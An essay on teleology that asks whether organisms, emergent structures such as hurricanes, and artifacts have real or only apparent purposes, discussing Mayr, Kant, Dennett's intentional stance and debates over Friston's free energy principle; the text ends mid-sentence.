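# Real and Apparent Purpose in Emergent Systems, Living Things and Artifacts

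## What it means for something to have a purpose

In the ordinary sense of the word, a thing has a purpose if it is for something or works towards some end. People readily attribute purposes to tools and to their own actions. They attribute them almost as readily to the parts and behaviour of living things, although these have no designer in modern biology, and occasionally to rivers and storms. Philosophers and biologists have argued since antiquity about which of these attributions are literally true. A heart, a hurricane and a chipped stone illustrate the difficulty.

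A heart pumps blood. It also makes a thumping sound, which doctors find useful, but hardly anyone thinks hearts are there to make that sound. A hurricane looks at least as orderly as a heart. Warm sea water evaporates, the moist air rises and gives off heat as its vapour condenses, and more air flows in underneath, which can keep the storm going for days while it stays over warm water. Yet it sounds odd to ask what a hurricane is for. A stone with a sharp, chipped edge is harder to judge. Somebody may have struck flakes off it to make a knife, or it may have chipped as it rolled down a hillside, and it could look exactly the same either way.

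Purpose is hard to judge partly because it involves three separate questions. The first is how the thing came to be. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and kept their owners alive long enough to breed. A hurricane forms from the past few days' weather, and either a toolmaker or a rockfall broke the stone. The second question is what the thing tends towards now. The heart speeds up when the body needs more oxygen and the hurricane holds its shape, but the stone lies still however it was broken. The third is what purpose an observer attributes to the thing. A walker who picks up the stone and thinks "knife" is guessing its past from its shape, and may be wrong.

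We can sometimes answer one of these questions without being able to answer the others. William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two hundred years before anyone had a theory of natural selection. Even if the heart's evolutionary history is what makes pumping its purpose, Harvey could recognise that purpose without knowing the history.

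### Functions, goals and end points

A hurricane is a clear case of an emergent structure, an ordered pattern that arises from the interaction of many parts without a plan for the whole. A growing embryo may be another case, depending on whether its genes amount to a plan, which is disputed.

A function is what a part or trait is for, such as pumping blood for the heart. It has to be more than something the part does, or the heart would also have the function of making a thumping sound, and noses would have the function of holding up glasses. Most accounts also try to allow a part to have a function it fails to perform. A heart too weak to move the blood can only be a bad pump if pumping is still what it is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the philosopher Robert Cummins rejects this requirement, and on his approach a heart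 that cannot circulate enough blood lacks the function.

A goal is the end state of a directed process or system, as the adult frog is for a growing tadpole. "Purpose" covers both functions and goals.

Many things have functions but are not the kind of thing that can have goals. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) gives the example of a stag's antlers, where it makes sense to ask what they are for but not what their goal is. Goals belong to processes and behaviour. The goal of a behaviour can also be attributed to the whole animal, so we can say either that the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place or that this is the swallow's own goal in flying south. Functions cannot always be attributed to the whole animal in this way.

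Not every process that ends has a goal. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, complained that philosophers had used one Greek word, *telos*, for two different things. The adult is the *telos* of the fertilised egg in the sense of a goal. A rainstorm has a *telos* only in the sense that the rain stops, and a river only in the sense that it runs into the sea. Mayr called processes like these "teleomatic". They follow automatically from natural laws such as gravity, and they stop when their energy runs out or something gets in the way. By this reasoning, a hurricane that dies out over land has an end but no goal. This distinction is less secure than Mayr made it sound. Tugby, in *Teleology*, counts thermostats as arguably goal-directed and thinks the water cycle and the rock cycle might well be too. If the water cycle qualifies, it is hard to see why a hurricane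 should not at least be a candidate.

A behaviour's function and its goal are often, but not always, the same thing. Okasha observes that if a bird dances to attract a mate, it seems to make no difference whether we call attracting a mate the function of the dance or its goal. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright offered a case where the two differ. Some freshwater plankton swim up and down each day. Wright took the goal of this movement to be a steady level of light, because experimenters can check this by moving artificial lights. He thought its function was a steady supply of oxygen, which normally varies with sunlight.

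Okasha accepts the lesson of the example but corrects its biology. Light is the main cue that the animals respond to, but oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit. The leading hypothesis is that the daily journey keeps them away from predators. So the behaviour tracks light, but natural selection has favoured it for a benefit other than light itself.

Wright also thought that a function could be a later consequence of reaching the goal, but Okasha is more doubtful. If a behaviour leads to a goal, and reaching the goal has a consequence that helps the animal survive, then reaching the goal also helps the animal survive, so the goal has as good a claim to be the function. Calling one link in this chain "the" function is partly a matter of convention. This may also apply to the plankton. If their predators hunt by sight, dim water is a cause of safety, not just a correlate. Still, a lamp in a tank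 with no fish should separate dim water from safety, because the animals could go on tracking the light with no predator to avoid. That seems enough to show that discovering what a behaviour is directed at does not settle what it is good for.

### From Plato's craftsman to natural selection

Teleology, from *telos*, a goal or purpose, and *logos*, an account, means explaining a thing by the end it serves. Writers also use the word for the phenomena that seem to call for such an explanation. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, trace a split in teleological thinking back to the fourth century BCE. In the *Timaeus*, Plato described the world as the work of a divine craftsman, the Demiurge, who arranged disorderly material according to his own idea of the good. On this view, a thing's purpose comes from outside it, from what its maker intended, so the eye is for seeing in the same way that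 a chair is for sitting on.

Aristotle explained purpose in living things without appealing to a craftsman. He thought that each kind of animal has needs that follow from its way of life, and that it has its parts because of those needs. The purpose is internal, meaning that it belongs to the animal and concerns what is good for that animal. One gap in this approach is that it takes the needs as given. An Aristotelian can say that fish have swim bladders because they need to keep from sinking or floating up, but this doesn't explain why fish need to regulate their buoyancy, or whether they would need to if they had no such organ. Modern biologists want an explanation of the need as well as the part.

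Plato's teleology is the kind that resembles later natural theology, the attempt to learn about God by studying nature. The best-known statement of natural theology is William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802). Paley inferred a designer from things like the human eye, whose parts fit their use as closely as the parts of a watch do. He went further, arguing that an intelligent creator was necessary because no other cause could produce such an effect.

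In 1859, Charles Darwin removed the need to infer a designer from the way the parts of living things fit their use. Organisms vary, they pass some of this variation to their offspring, and some of the inherited variation affects which of them survive and breed. Over many generations, this is enough to produce parts that fit their use without anyone intending it.

People were already arguing in Darwin's lifetime about whether he had got rid of purpose or explained it. The botanist Asa Gray congratulated him in 1874 on having brought teleology back into natural science, and Darwin replied that the remark especially pleased him. Mayr insists that Darwin gave up teleology soon after adopting natural selection, and attributes any appearance to the contrary to careless language. Dresow and Love side with those who think Darwin was in an important sense a teleologist, since he continued to explain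 parts by their usefulness. The disagreement seems to be largely about the word "teleology". Mayr mainly wants to deny that anything steers evolution towards a destination, and Gray's compliment doesn't imply that anything does.

### Why Pittendrigh wanted a new word

In the decades after Darwin's death, confidence in natural selection fell, and some of his successors turned to theories of directed evolution. These theories held that life drives itself towards greater complexity, perhaps with human beings as the high point. The philosopher Henri Bergson attributed this drive to a vital impulse, the *élan vital*. By the 1940s, in Mayr's account, no competent biologist still believed in a final cause of evolution, but these theories had left biologists nervous about any mention of purpose. Some would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them.

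The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought that this nervousness had harmed the study of adaptation. In a 1958 chapter he argued that an "aura of design, purpose or end-directedness" is the essential feature of adaptation and had also been its greatest burden, because it recalled Aristotle. He proposed to call end-directed systems "teleonomic", from *telos* and *nomos*, law. Biologists could then describe an animal's behaviour as directed at an end without committing themselves to the view that the end causes the behaviour. Others had held that view, but as Dresow and Love point out, Aristotle never did; he kept the reason for a thing's existence separate from the cause that produces it.

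The word "teleonomy" had some success in the 1960s and 1970s, but people used it to mean different things. Mayr restricted it to processes and behaviour controlled by a program, especially a genetic one. George C. Williams used it for the study of the functions of traits. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod used it for the basic "project" of all living things. Meanwhile the word was becoming less necessary, because philosophers in the 1970s argued that natural selection already supplies a respectable form of teleological explanation. For example, hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. This explains hearts by their effects without putting any effect before its cause.

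Dresow and Love conclude that teleonomy is "an amorphous and arguably unnecessary concept". They treat it as roughly a synonym for goal-directedness, with no agreement about which things it covers. They allow that it could have been useful for distinguishing the phenomenon from its explanation, but they think context almost always makes clear which one a writer means. Their criticism seems fair, if limited. The word made it acceptable for biologists to talk about goals without settling what a goal is.

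### Monod's puzzle and Mayr's list

Monod's *Chance and Necessity*, published in French in 1970, starts from the rule that science must treat nature as objective, so no explanation may appeal to a plan or intention in nature. But objective observation also shows that organisms constantly act towards ends, and Monod counted this among the most basic characteristics of living things. The Danny Reviews review of the book describes the conflict as an apparent contradiction. Monod responded by dividing the problem, explaining end-directed activity by control mechanisms inside the organism and the presence of those mechanisms by natural selection. This may well explain how the activity comes about, but it doesn't establish whether the activity has a purpose or only appears to have one.

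Mayr collected the reasons why biologists distrust talk of purpose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his list of four:

- It implies a special life force.
- It requires backward causation, because a future outcome would have to explain a present trait.
- It conflicts with mechanistic explanation, for both of the reasons above.
- It sees the action of a mind where there is none.

Mayr thought none of these objections counted against a careful Darwinian. He granted that the charge about a life force was fair against Bergson, and against Hans Driesch, an embryologist who had explained development by a non-physical agency called entelechy. He answered the objection about backward causation with the idea of a program. When a turtle starts to swim to the shore, she has not yet laid her eggs, but the instructions that guide her already exist. Carrying out those instructions breaks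 no physical law, so it does not conflict with mechanism either. As for minds, he avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" when writing about animals and plants, and held that "goal-directed" was strictly descriptive.

Okasha regards the genetic program as at best a metaphor, because genes respond to their surroundings throughout development and do not simply issue instructions. But the reply about backward causation can largely do without a genetic program, since the cause could be any state of the animal that exists before the behaviour, or a history in which earlier behaviour of the same kind was beneficial. The reply about minds is weaker, because calling a term descriptive does not show that there is something in the animal for it to describe. Okasha takes seriously the possibility that people project goals onto living things, ascribing to nature something that lies only in their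 own way of seeing it.

### Does evolution have a goal, or do its products?

The claim that evolution itself has a goal is easily confused with the claim that its products, organisms and their activities, have goals. Darwinism rejects the first claim. Individuals in each generation vary, some do better than others in the conditions of the moment, and good adaptation results. Pittendrigh described the outcome as a patchwork of makeshifts which natural selection accepts in hindsight and without foresight. Okasha stresses that one can deny that evolution has a goal and accept that organisms do, as most of the biologists who took up "teleonomy" did. A swallow, for example, may be trying to get somewhere even if the evolution of swallows had no goal.

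But that the two are compatible does not show that organisms have goals, let alone that hurricanes lack them. People hold five different views on the matter. One is that purpose exists only in the observer, who sees an aim in whatever happened to last. A milder view, with roots in Immanuel Kant, is that describing a system as if it had goals can be justified simply by how much it helps us understand or predict the system. A third is that natural selection creates real purposes, because a trait is for whatever effect led selection to preserve it. A fourth is that real purposes arise from self-maintenance, where each part helps maintain an organization that it depends on. The fifth, which grew out of research on feedback in animals and machines, is that a goal shows in a system's present behaviour, when the system reaches the same end from different starting points and returns to it after a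 disturbance.

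## The view that purpose is read into whatever has lasted

The most sceptical of the five views is that purpose exists only for someone looking back. Things form and many of them break up, so a later observer finds a world full of sturdy, well-fitted structures and supposes that something was aiming to produce them. The case for this view is stronger than it may sound, because survival alone can make structures look quite convincingly purposeful.

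### How survival imitates an aim

Suppose 1,000 structures form at the same time, such as piles of stones on a windy hill or clumps of molecules in a pond. Half are durable and lose 10% of their number in each period, and the other half are fragile and lose 50%. After five periods, about 295 durable structures remain (500 × 0.9⁵) and about 16 fragile ones (500 × 0.5⁵). The durable share has risen from half to 95%, although no structure has copied itself, become stronger or responded to anything. This is sorting by survival, a change in a collection that happens only because some members last longer than others.

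The collection also seems to improve, losing 30% of its members in the first period but only about 13% in the fifth. The loss rate falls because most of the fragile structures have gone. Each durable structure is exactly as likely to break in the fifth period as in the first. Somebody who recorded only the totals might reasonably think that the structures were learning to hold together, or that something was repairing them.

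An observer who sees only the survivors is in a worse position. Half of the structures formed fragile, but this observer would naturally guess that nearly all of them formed durable. Each of the 16 fragile survivors had a 1 in 32 chance of lasting, but the observer may credit them with some hidden strength. The observer may also suppose that whatever the survivors have in common is there to help them last. Imagine that the durable structures contain a mineral that makes them both hard and grey. Nearly all the survivors would be grey, so greyness would look important to survival, even though it did nothing. A record of the 689 structures that broke up would show how common the fragile kind had been, but it would not show whether greyness mattered. For that, the observer would need a structure with only one of the two traits.

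The same effect occurs even if the structures don't all form at once. Martinez-Saito (2025), in *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter*, points out that where new things keep appearing and old ones keep vanishing, the long-lived ones are the most likely to be observed. If the pond produced equal numbers of durable and fragile structures in every period, the durable ones would eventually outnumber the fragile ones five to one, since they last ten periods on average and the fragile ones only two. An observer could arrive at almost any time and get the same false impression.

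In *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, a paper on how the Earth's biosphere came to be so stable, Lenton (2025) mentions the weak anthropic principle, which here means that we would not exist to observe a biosphere that had failed. Our biosphere's survival is therefore weak evidence that anything worked to keep it going.

A single system can give a similar impression without belonging to any collection. Lenton describes the "homeostat", a machine that Ross Ashby demonstrated in the late 1940s. Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, and wanted to explain how living things come to regulate themselves. A system of this kind keeps changing while its behaviour is unstable. When it happens on a stable arrangement, it stays there by definition. The search can be entirely random, but a spectator would probably say that the system had looked for stability and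 found it.

### Naming the goal afterwards

Even an observer who has seen everything has some freedom in choosing which result to call the goal. A swallow's autumn flight ends further south, in a warmer place, at a particular reed bed, with the bird lighter than when it set off. Afterwards we could call any of these results the flight's purpose, and nothing in that one flight would prove us wrong. Okasha makes the general point that a process's actual behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined. We also can't just say that the goal is wherever the behaviour ends, because a salmon may head for the stream where it hatched and find it dried up.

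Gershenson and Heylighen argue in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* that an observer decides what counts as order in a system, because organization means structure with a purpose and the observer sets the purpose. One of their examples comes from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer. When ice cream melts on the kitchen table, we say that it has lost its organization, because we wanted it frozen. Physically, it has reached equilibrium with the room, as it earlier did with the freezer, and we could equally well call the melted state ordered. They also describe a simulated swarm whose members start scattered and motionless. As the members gather towards the centre, their positions become more alike and their velocities more varied, so the swarm gets more or less orderly depending on which we measure.

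The ice cream example seems a little weaker on inspection, because the observer chose the word "disorganized" but not the temperature. Ice cream in a warm room warms up no matter who is watching, and it will not stop at ten below zero because someone has named that as its goal. Gershenson and Heylighen allow for this, since they say that self-organization does not depend wholly on the observer. The observer adds the claim that one end state is the point of the process. The sceptic doubts that claim, so the example still has some force. Naming the end in advance is a partial safeguard, because someone who predicts that next year's swallows will also reach a warm place, from different starting points and in different winds, could turn out to be wrong.

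### Spandrels and adaptive stories

The best-known criticism of assigning purposes after the fact is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, which the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin published in 1979. They used "spandrels" to mean the tapering triangular spaces that inevitably form where a dome rests on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, artists filled these existing spaces with mosaics that fit so neatly that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for the pictures.

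Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often made the visitor's mistake by dividing an organism into traits, thinking of a benefit for each one, and treating a plausible story as an explanation. In their view, biologists whose story failed would look for a different benefit, and seldom considered that the trait might be a by-product of how the body grows. One of their examples was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. He put a stuffed male near two nests three times, once before the females had laid and twice afterwards. The resident males were much less aggressive the last two times. Barash argued that a male has less to fear from a rival once his mate has laid her eggs. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the birds had simply got used to the dummy. The obvious check was to show the dummy to some males for the first time after the eggs had appeared.

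The standard reply is that biologists can test adaptive hypotheses. Another team repeated Barash's bluebird experiment, with some changes, on eastern bluebirds and could not confirm his conclusion. Other hypotheses have held up better, such as the idea that drab colours protect male guppies from predators. In the 1970s John Endler moved guppies in Trinidad from water with a dangerous predator to a stream whose only predator was much less dangerous. If the hypothesis was right, the males' descendants should have become more colourful, and within about two years they had. The prediction came before the result, so Endler could not have fitted his explanation to it.

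It seems right, then, to distrust any claim of purpose that rests only on a plausible story, but some claims rest on more than that. The spandrels are also an odd example for someone who thinks that purpose is always read into things, because they are by-products of a dome and arches that really were built to roof a church.

### Is there such a kind of thing as a goal-directed process?

A sceptic can accept Endler's result and still deny that it reveals a purpose. Endler tested whether colour affects survival, which is a matter of cause and effect. Okasha questions the general category, asking whether goal-directed things form a natural kind. A natural kind is a class whose members share something in nature, apart from our habit of grouping them, as all samples of gold share an atomic structure. Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel disagreed about how to define goal-directedness, but both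 assumed that goal-directed things do form a natural kind. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt this.

Okasha first observes that biologists don't use the term "goal-directed" much, although neuroscientists and psychologists do, whereas "function" is everywhere in biology. He admits that this proves little. A stronger reason for doubt is that the class is so mixed. It supposedly includes the growth of a tadpole, the control of body temperature, foraging, writing an article and the running of an engine. All of these tend to reach some end point despite disturbances, but we learn nothing about how a salmon finds its stream from knowing how a salamander regrows a leg. His last reason is psychological. Many studies suggest that people are inclined from a young age to see purpose where there is none, and scientists and philosophers may share the inclination. Perhaps these processes have in common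 only that they remind us of somebody trying to do something, in which case goal-directedness would be a projection.

The variety of the class is probably the best of these reasons, but it may give the sceptic little support. "Jade" is a name for two different minerals, so it isn't a natural kind either, but any given jade bracelet is still made of one or the other. Similarly, a salmon and a tadpole could have goals in different senses, or only the salmon could have one. Okasha himself thinks some animals probably act on inner representations of what they want.

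He also presents projection as one of two options. The other is that goal-directed processes share an internal feature. He considers Mayr's program a poor candidate for this feature and prefers an inner state that represents the end and helps to bring it about. If no such feature exists, or if it picks out the wrong processes, he thinks we should give up the idea that goal-directed processes form a natural kind. He calls his answers provisional.

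### The free energy principle

The most formal version of the idea that lasting things look purposeful comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, argues that any system that lasts and keeps a boundary will appear to predict its surroundings and to act so as to preserve itself. This is one form of his free energy principle. The word "appear" matters, and he uses it throughout. The argument goes roughly as follows:

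1. Take a system that random disturbances keep jostling but that stays within a characteristic range of states. Over a long enough time, the share of its time that it spends in each state settles to a fixed value. We can treat that value as the state's probability, *p*.
2. Define the "surprise" of a state as −ln *p*. This has nothing to do with feeling surprised; it is just a number that is larger for rarer states. A state that the system is in half the time has a surprise of about 0.7, and one that it is in 1% of the time has a surprise of about 4.6. For a fish, being out of water is very surprising.
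3. Suppose that the system has a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates its inside from its outside statistically. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. Friston's example is the surface of a cell. He divides the blanket into "sensory" states, through which the outside affects the inside, and "active" states, through which the inside affects the outside.
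4. A system that stays within its usual range must, on average, drift from rarer states back towards commoner ones. So its inner and active states seem to move in whatever way reduces surprise.
5. Which states are common depends partly on conditions outside, and the inner states have no direct contact with these. But the two sides affect each other through the blanket, so each inner state tends to go with certain outside conditions. We can therefore read the inner state as if it encoded a guess about the outside.
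6. Free energy is surprise plus a measure of how far this guess is from the correct probabilities. That measure is never below zero, so surprise can never exceed free energy. We can then describe the system as reducing its free energy, which amounts to improving its guesses and acting to keep its conditions normal.

Much of the argument rests on the fourth step, which is close to being true by definition. If a thing did not tend to return to its usual states, they would not be its usual states. An earlier form of the argument was that systems that fail to minimise free energy cannot exist, so living systems must minimise it. Friston calls that "somewhat tautological", and he reversed the argument to say that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) describe the mathematics as a formal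 version of the truism that systems do, on average, what they do on average. They value it because it lets them express much of physics compactly. For purpose, though, it seems to mean that anything that lasts and has a blanket will automatically appear to predict.

### Is the boundary in the system or in the model?

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that Friston and his followers treat a Markov blanket as a feature of the world, when it is a feature of a scientist's model. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's work on networks of variables, where a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. A statistician can use the blanket to work out which variables to ignore. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket".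 They point out that a modeller has to choose which variable is the inside before there is any blanket to find, and that a different choice gives a different blanket.

Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex as an example. A tap from a doctor's hammer makes neurons in the patient's spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can make the same neurons fire. If we choose the brain's command as the inside, the firing of the neurons is one of its effects. The hammer is another cause of that effect, so by the rule it belongs to the blanket, which makes it part of the patient's boundary. If we choose the spinal neurons as the inside, we seem forced to say that they infer the doctor's intentions from the hammer. Bruineberg and colleagues remark that the neurons would then be a highly unusual kind of agent.

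Bruineberg and colleagues find similar choices in Friston's own demonstration and complain that he doesn't justify them. Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles with short-range forces between them and found a cluster with something like a cell membrane around it. To find it, he first picked out the eight most densely connected particles and called them the inside. He also counted only the electrochemical influences between particles and left out the mechanical forces that were also in the simulation.

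This leaves Friston's followers with a dilemma. They can treat blankets as statistical tools, which don't show where an organism ends or whether it predicts anything. If they instead say that the blankets are real boundaries, they need extra philosophical premises to establish what the mathematics was supposed to establish. Bruineberg and colleagues mention that Mel Andrews had already made a similar argument against a realist reading of the principle.

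Ramstead and colleagues deny that they have confused the map with the territory. They distinguish the scientist's model of a system from the system's own model of its surroundings, and say that the principle maps only those things in the world that behave like maps. The reply is coherent but relies on a very weak notion of a model. Any system that we can treat as estimating some quantity counts as representing it, and Ramstead and colleagues suggest that "estimator" may be a better word than "belief". In this sense a puddle could represent the recent rainfall. Nobody would conclude that the puddle wants anything, so the reply seems to defend the principle by making it nearly irrelevant to purpose.

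Other commentators look for a position in between. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, propose a continuum from blankets that are merely useful to blankets that are really there. A cell membrane would presumably be near the real end. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) treats the blanket as dependent on an observer, but the observer seems to be the creature itself, which needs some idea of its own boundary to work out what its actions have caused. This would be awkward for the sceptic, because the projection would not need an outside observer.

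Researchers also disagree about how many things have blankets. In 2013 Friston said that a candle flame cannot have one, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. Raja and colleagues later argued that the principle fails to cover some interesting systems for similar reasons. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that essentially all systems have blankets if they have enough variables, and that "soft" blankets, which are not entirely sealed, may account for flames. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* describes the principle more cautiously, as applying under specific conditions on how the inside and outside interact. If the broader claim is right, blankets are less useful for picking out purposeful things, because if flames have them, hurricanes probably do too.

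### Things that endure and things that correct

A granite pebble and a human body can both last for eighty years, the pebble because it is hard and the body partly because it shivers when it gets cold and seals its wounds. If a population of structures loses 10% of its members in each period, we can't tell from the number of survivors whether they last as pebbles do or as bodies do. The formal description doesn't separate the two either, since *The Markov blankets of life* applies the same division into inside, blanket and outside to a gas in a heat bath and to living organisms. We need to explain the work that organisms, as the paper also says, continuously do to preserve their unity.

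Martinez-Saito at least distinguishes a molecule, which chemical bonds hold together passively, from a living thing, which needs a constant supply of energy to prevent its own destruction. He proposes to measure how lifelike a thing is by multiplying its complexity by its lifetime. But a simple thing that lasts long enough can score as highly as a complex one with a shorter lifetime, so the score alone doesn't show which of them corrects for disturbances.

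Someone who thinks all purpose is projected could reply that correcting is just another way of lasting, and that calling a fall in body temperature an "error" already assumes what the temperature should be. This is a fair point about the word, but shivering starts when the body cools and stops when it has warmed up, whatever anyone calls it. A pebble does nothing comparable when it loses a chip. Sorting by survival cannot explain that difference by itself. Lenton notes that it can leave behind only things with features that help them last, but does not explain any tendency to acquire those features. If all 1,000 of the original structures had been fragile, about 31 would have remained after five periods, and they would have been just as fragile as at the start.

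## The view that goals are a useful way of describing

On a milder view than the sceptic's, we can say that shivering is for keeping warm simply because this helps us predict what a body will do or discover how it works, whether or not there is any further fact about what shivering is for. Immanuel Kant and the philosopher Daniel Dennett hold the best-known versions. Kant thought human beings could not understand living things without the idea of purpose. Dennett thinks we could in principle do without it, but only with an enormous amount of calculation.

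### Kant on natural purposes

The second half of Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790) deals with purpose in nature. Kant called an organism a "natural purpose", meaning a thing whose parts produce one another and exist for the sake of the whole. His example was a tree. It grows from the seed of another tree of its kind and builds itself from materials it takes in, and its leaves feed the branches that produced them. A watch meets only half of this definition, because its wheels exist for the sake of the whole but do not make one another. A watch also does not replace parts it has lost.

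Kant thought that this kind of organization cannot be explained in our usual way. We normally explain a material object by its parts, whose forces combine to produce the whole. In a tree the parts also depend on the whole, but the whole cannot produce its parts before it exists. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can make sense of this only by analogy with design, thinking of the tree as if someone's idea of the finished tree had come first and guided the making of its parts.

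Kant thought we need the idea of a plan because human understanding has to work from the parts to the whole, and he did not conclude that anyone had planned organisms. He imagined an understanding that would grasp the whole first, and allowed that it might find nature's ordinary mechanism sufficient to produce a tree. We never observe intentions in nature, he argued, but "merely add" the concept in our thinking. He therefore called the principle that organisms have purposes "regulative", a rule for conducting inquiry, and not "constitutive", a statement about what the objects are like. He applied the same restriction to God, holding that organisms show only that we cannot conceive of them without an intelligent cause. Twelve years later, Paley claimed to prove that such a cause exists.

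An investigator who uses the idea of purpose as a rule for inquiry asks what each part is for. William Harvey seems to have worked in this way. The chemist Robert Boyle recalled asking him what had made him think of the circulation of the blood. Harvey answered that the valves in the veins let blood pass towards the heart but not away from it, and he doubted that nature had put so many valves there without a purpose. Kant also insisted that investigators keep looking for mechanisms, because saying that a supreme architect made the forms of living things does not explain how they arise.

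Kant did not expect the search for mechanisms to succeed completely. He wrote that it was absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by laws of nature that no intention had ordered. This claim has aged badly, because natural selection needs no plan and biologists now understand a good deal about how grass grows. Kant had hedged somewhat, since he also thought it presumptuous to claim that nature contained no such mechanism. But if people can understand organisms without the idea of a plan, then talk of purpose is optional, and only its results can justify it.

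### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) judges talk of goals by how well it predicts behavior. His main example is a chess player who can try to predict a computer opponent's next move in three ways.

The player could take the "physical stance", which means using the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to predict its reply. The player would have to trace the effects of each typed move through all the circuits to the printed reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could do it. We mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that a flooded computer will not reply.

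A player who takes the "design stance" ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that it will work as its makers intended. Anyone with a copy of the program could predict the computer's move by following the instructions by hand. The prediction will be wrong if a component has failed.

A player who takes the "intentional stance" treats the computer as an agent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then works out its best move. This assumes that the program is good as well as running properly. According to Dennett, the best chess programs were already too complicated in 1971 for their own designers to predict from the design stance. A player using the intentional stance can seldom predict the exact move, but Dennett later estimated that the player can usually rule out about 90% of the legal ones.

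Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether a chess computer really wants to win, because the player's calculation is the same whether we call the machine's goal a desire or a "goal-specification". The choice of stance is practical. A player can refuse to take the intentional stance, which treats the computer as an agent, but must then accept being checkmated, he said. The same person can take that stance while playing the computer and treat it as a piece of wiring while repairing it.

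The stance also works on many things besides computers. For example, we can use it to predict that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go for the cheese. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) extends it to clams, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second-best.

If this method applies to lightning, it may apply to everything. Dennett imagines someone explaining why a lectern stays put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there. He rejects this because we already knew the lectern would not move and made up a desire to match, so the desire gives us no predictive power. The same reasoning rules out attributing desires to the pebble, and probably to the hurricane too. A storm seeking the warm water that feeds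 it should turn away from land, but large-scale winds steer hurricanes, and many drift ashore and die out.

### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett tries to explain what we have found when this sort of prediction succeeds. He starts with a picture made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Sending the picture dot by dot would take 900 bits. But if every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white, starting with black, we can send that short rule instead. If a few dots break the rule, we can list them as exceptions and still send fewer bits. It takes ten bits to identify one of 900 dots, so nine exceptions would add only about 90 bits. The saving shrinks as the exceptions increase, and when each dot is as likely to break the rule as to follow it, there is no pattern left.

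For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Giving the picture a name, such as "F", doesn't count as a short description, because a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names about as long as the list.

We often accept some errors for the sake of brevity. The description "stripes, with a quarter of the dots wrong" leaves out which dots are wrong, but it is enough for many uses. Descriptions of goals are similar: "the computer is trying to win" does not specify any of the computer's moves and will sometimes mislead us, but it is far better than guessing.

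Dennett's next example shows that such a pattern can exist even where the physics is simple and completely visible. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is played on a grid of squares that are either on or off. Each square has eight neighbours. If exactly three of them are on, the square is on at the next step; if exactly two are, it stays as it was; otherwise it goes off. This rule produces emergent structures such as the "glider", a group of five squares that moves diagonally across the grid. In principle, somebody could use gliders and similar structures to build a chess-playing computer, which would take up roughly ten trillion squares.

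Somebody who knew only the rule could predict this computer perfectly, but would have to work out the state of trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of steps. Somebody who looked at the same squares and recognised that the computer was playing chess could work out its likely move in their head.

This puts Dennett between two more familiar positions. Jerry Fodor, a strong realist, held that beliefs and desires are real only if there are matching structures in the brain. Richard Rorty, as Dennett reads him, thought that the pattern exists only for the people who see it. Dennett argues against Rorty that we don't get to decide whether a description predicts well. Astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but nobody has got rich by betting on their predictions. So Dennett doesn't think goals are merely a convenient fiction.

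Dennett isn't a plain realist either, because he thinks there may be no single correct account of what somebody wants. Two observers could ascribe different beliefs and desires to the same woman and predict her equally well overall, while disagreeing in particular cases, even on a matter of life and death. Each would treat their own wrong predictions as noise. Dennett thinks no deeper fact need settle which of them described her real desires, whereas a plain realist would insist that at most one of them had. He calls his position "mild realism", but declines to say whether it is really realism or instrumentalism, the view that a theory is only a tool for prediction.

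The criterion is broad. A planet's orbit also has a short description, but no one thinks the planet wants to go round the sun. It seems that something has a goal only if a description in terms of goals itself explains its behavior, and the law of gravitation already explains the planet's orbit better.

### Explanations with and without goals

Most talk of goals in biology concerns things much less like a chess player, such as hearts and genes. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, ask when such talk helps. They distinguish "algorithmic" explanations, which go through a mechanism step by step without mentioning purpose, from "teleonomic" explanations, which rely partly on a purpose. An algorithmic explanation of the heart would fill a book, covering the flow of blood through elastic vessels and the chemistry of muscle and nerve.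 The teleonomic explanation, that the heart is for pumping blood, leaves out nearly all of this but is sometimes all anyone needs to know.

They also ask whether the thing is even a candidate for having goals. Roughly, it is a candidate if it can maintain itself and reproduce without having to occupy a particular place in something larger. A cheetah can do this and a heart cannot. They do not try to decide which candidates really have goals. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases:

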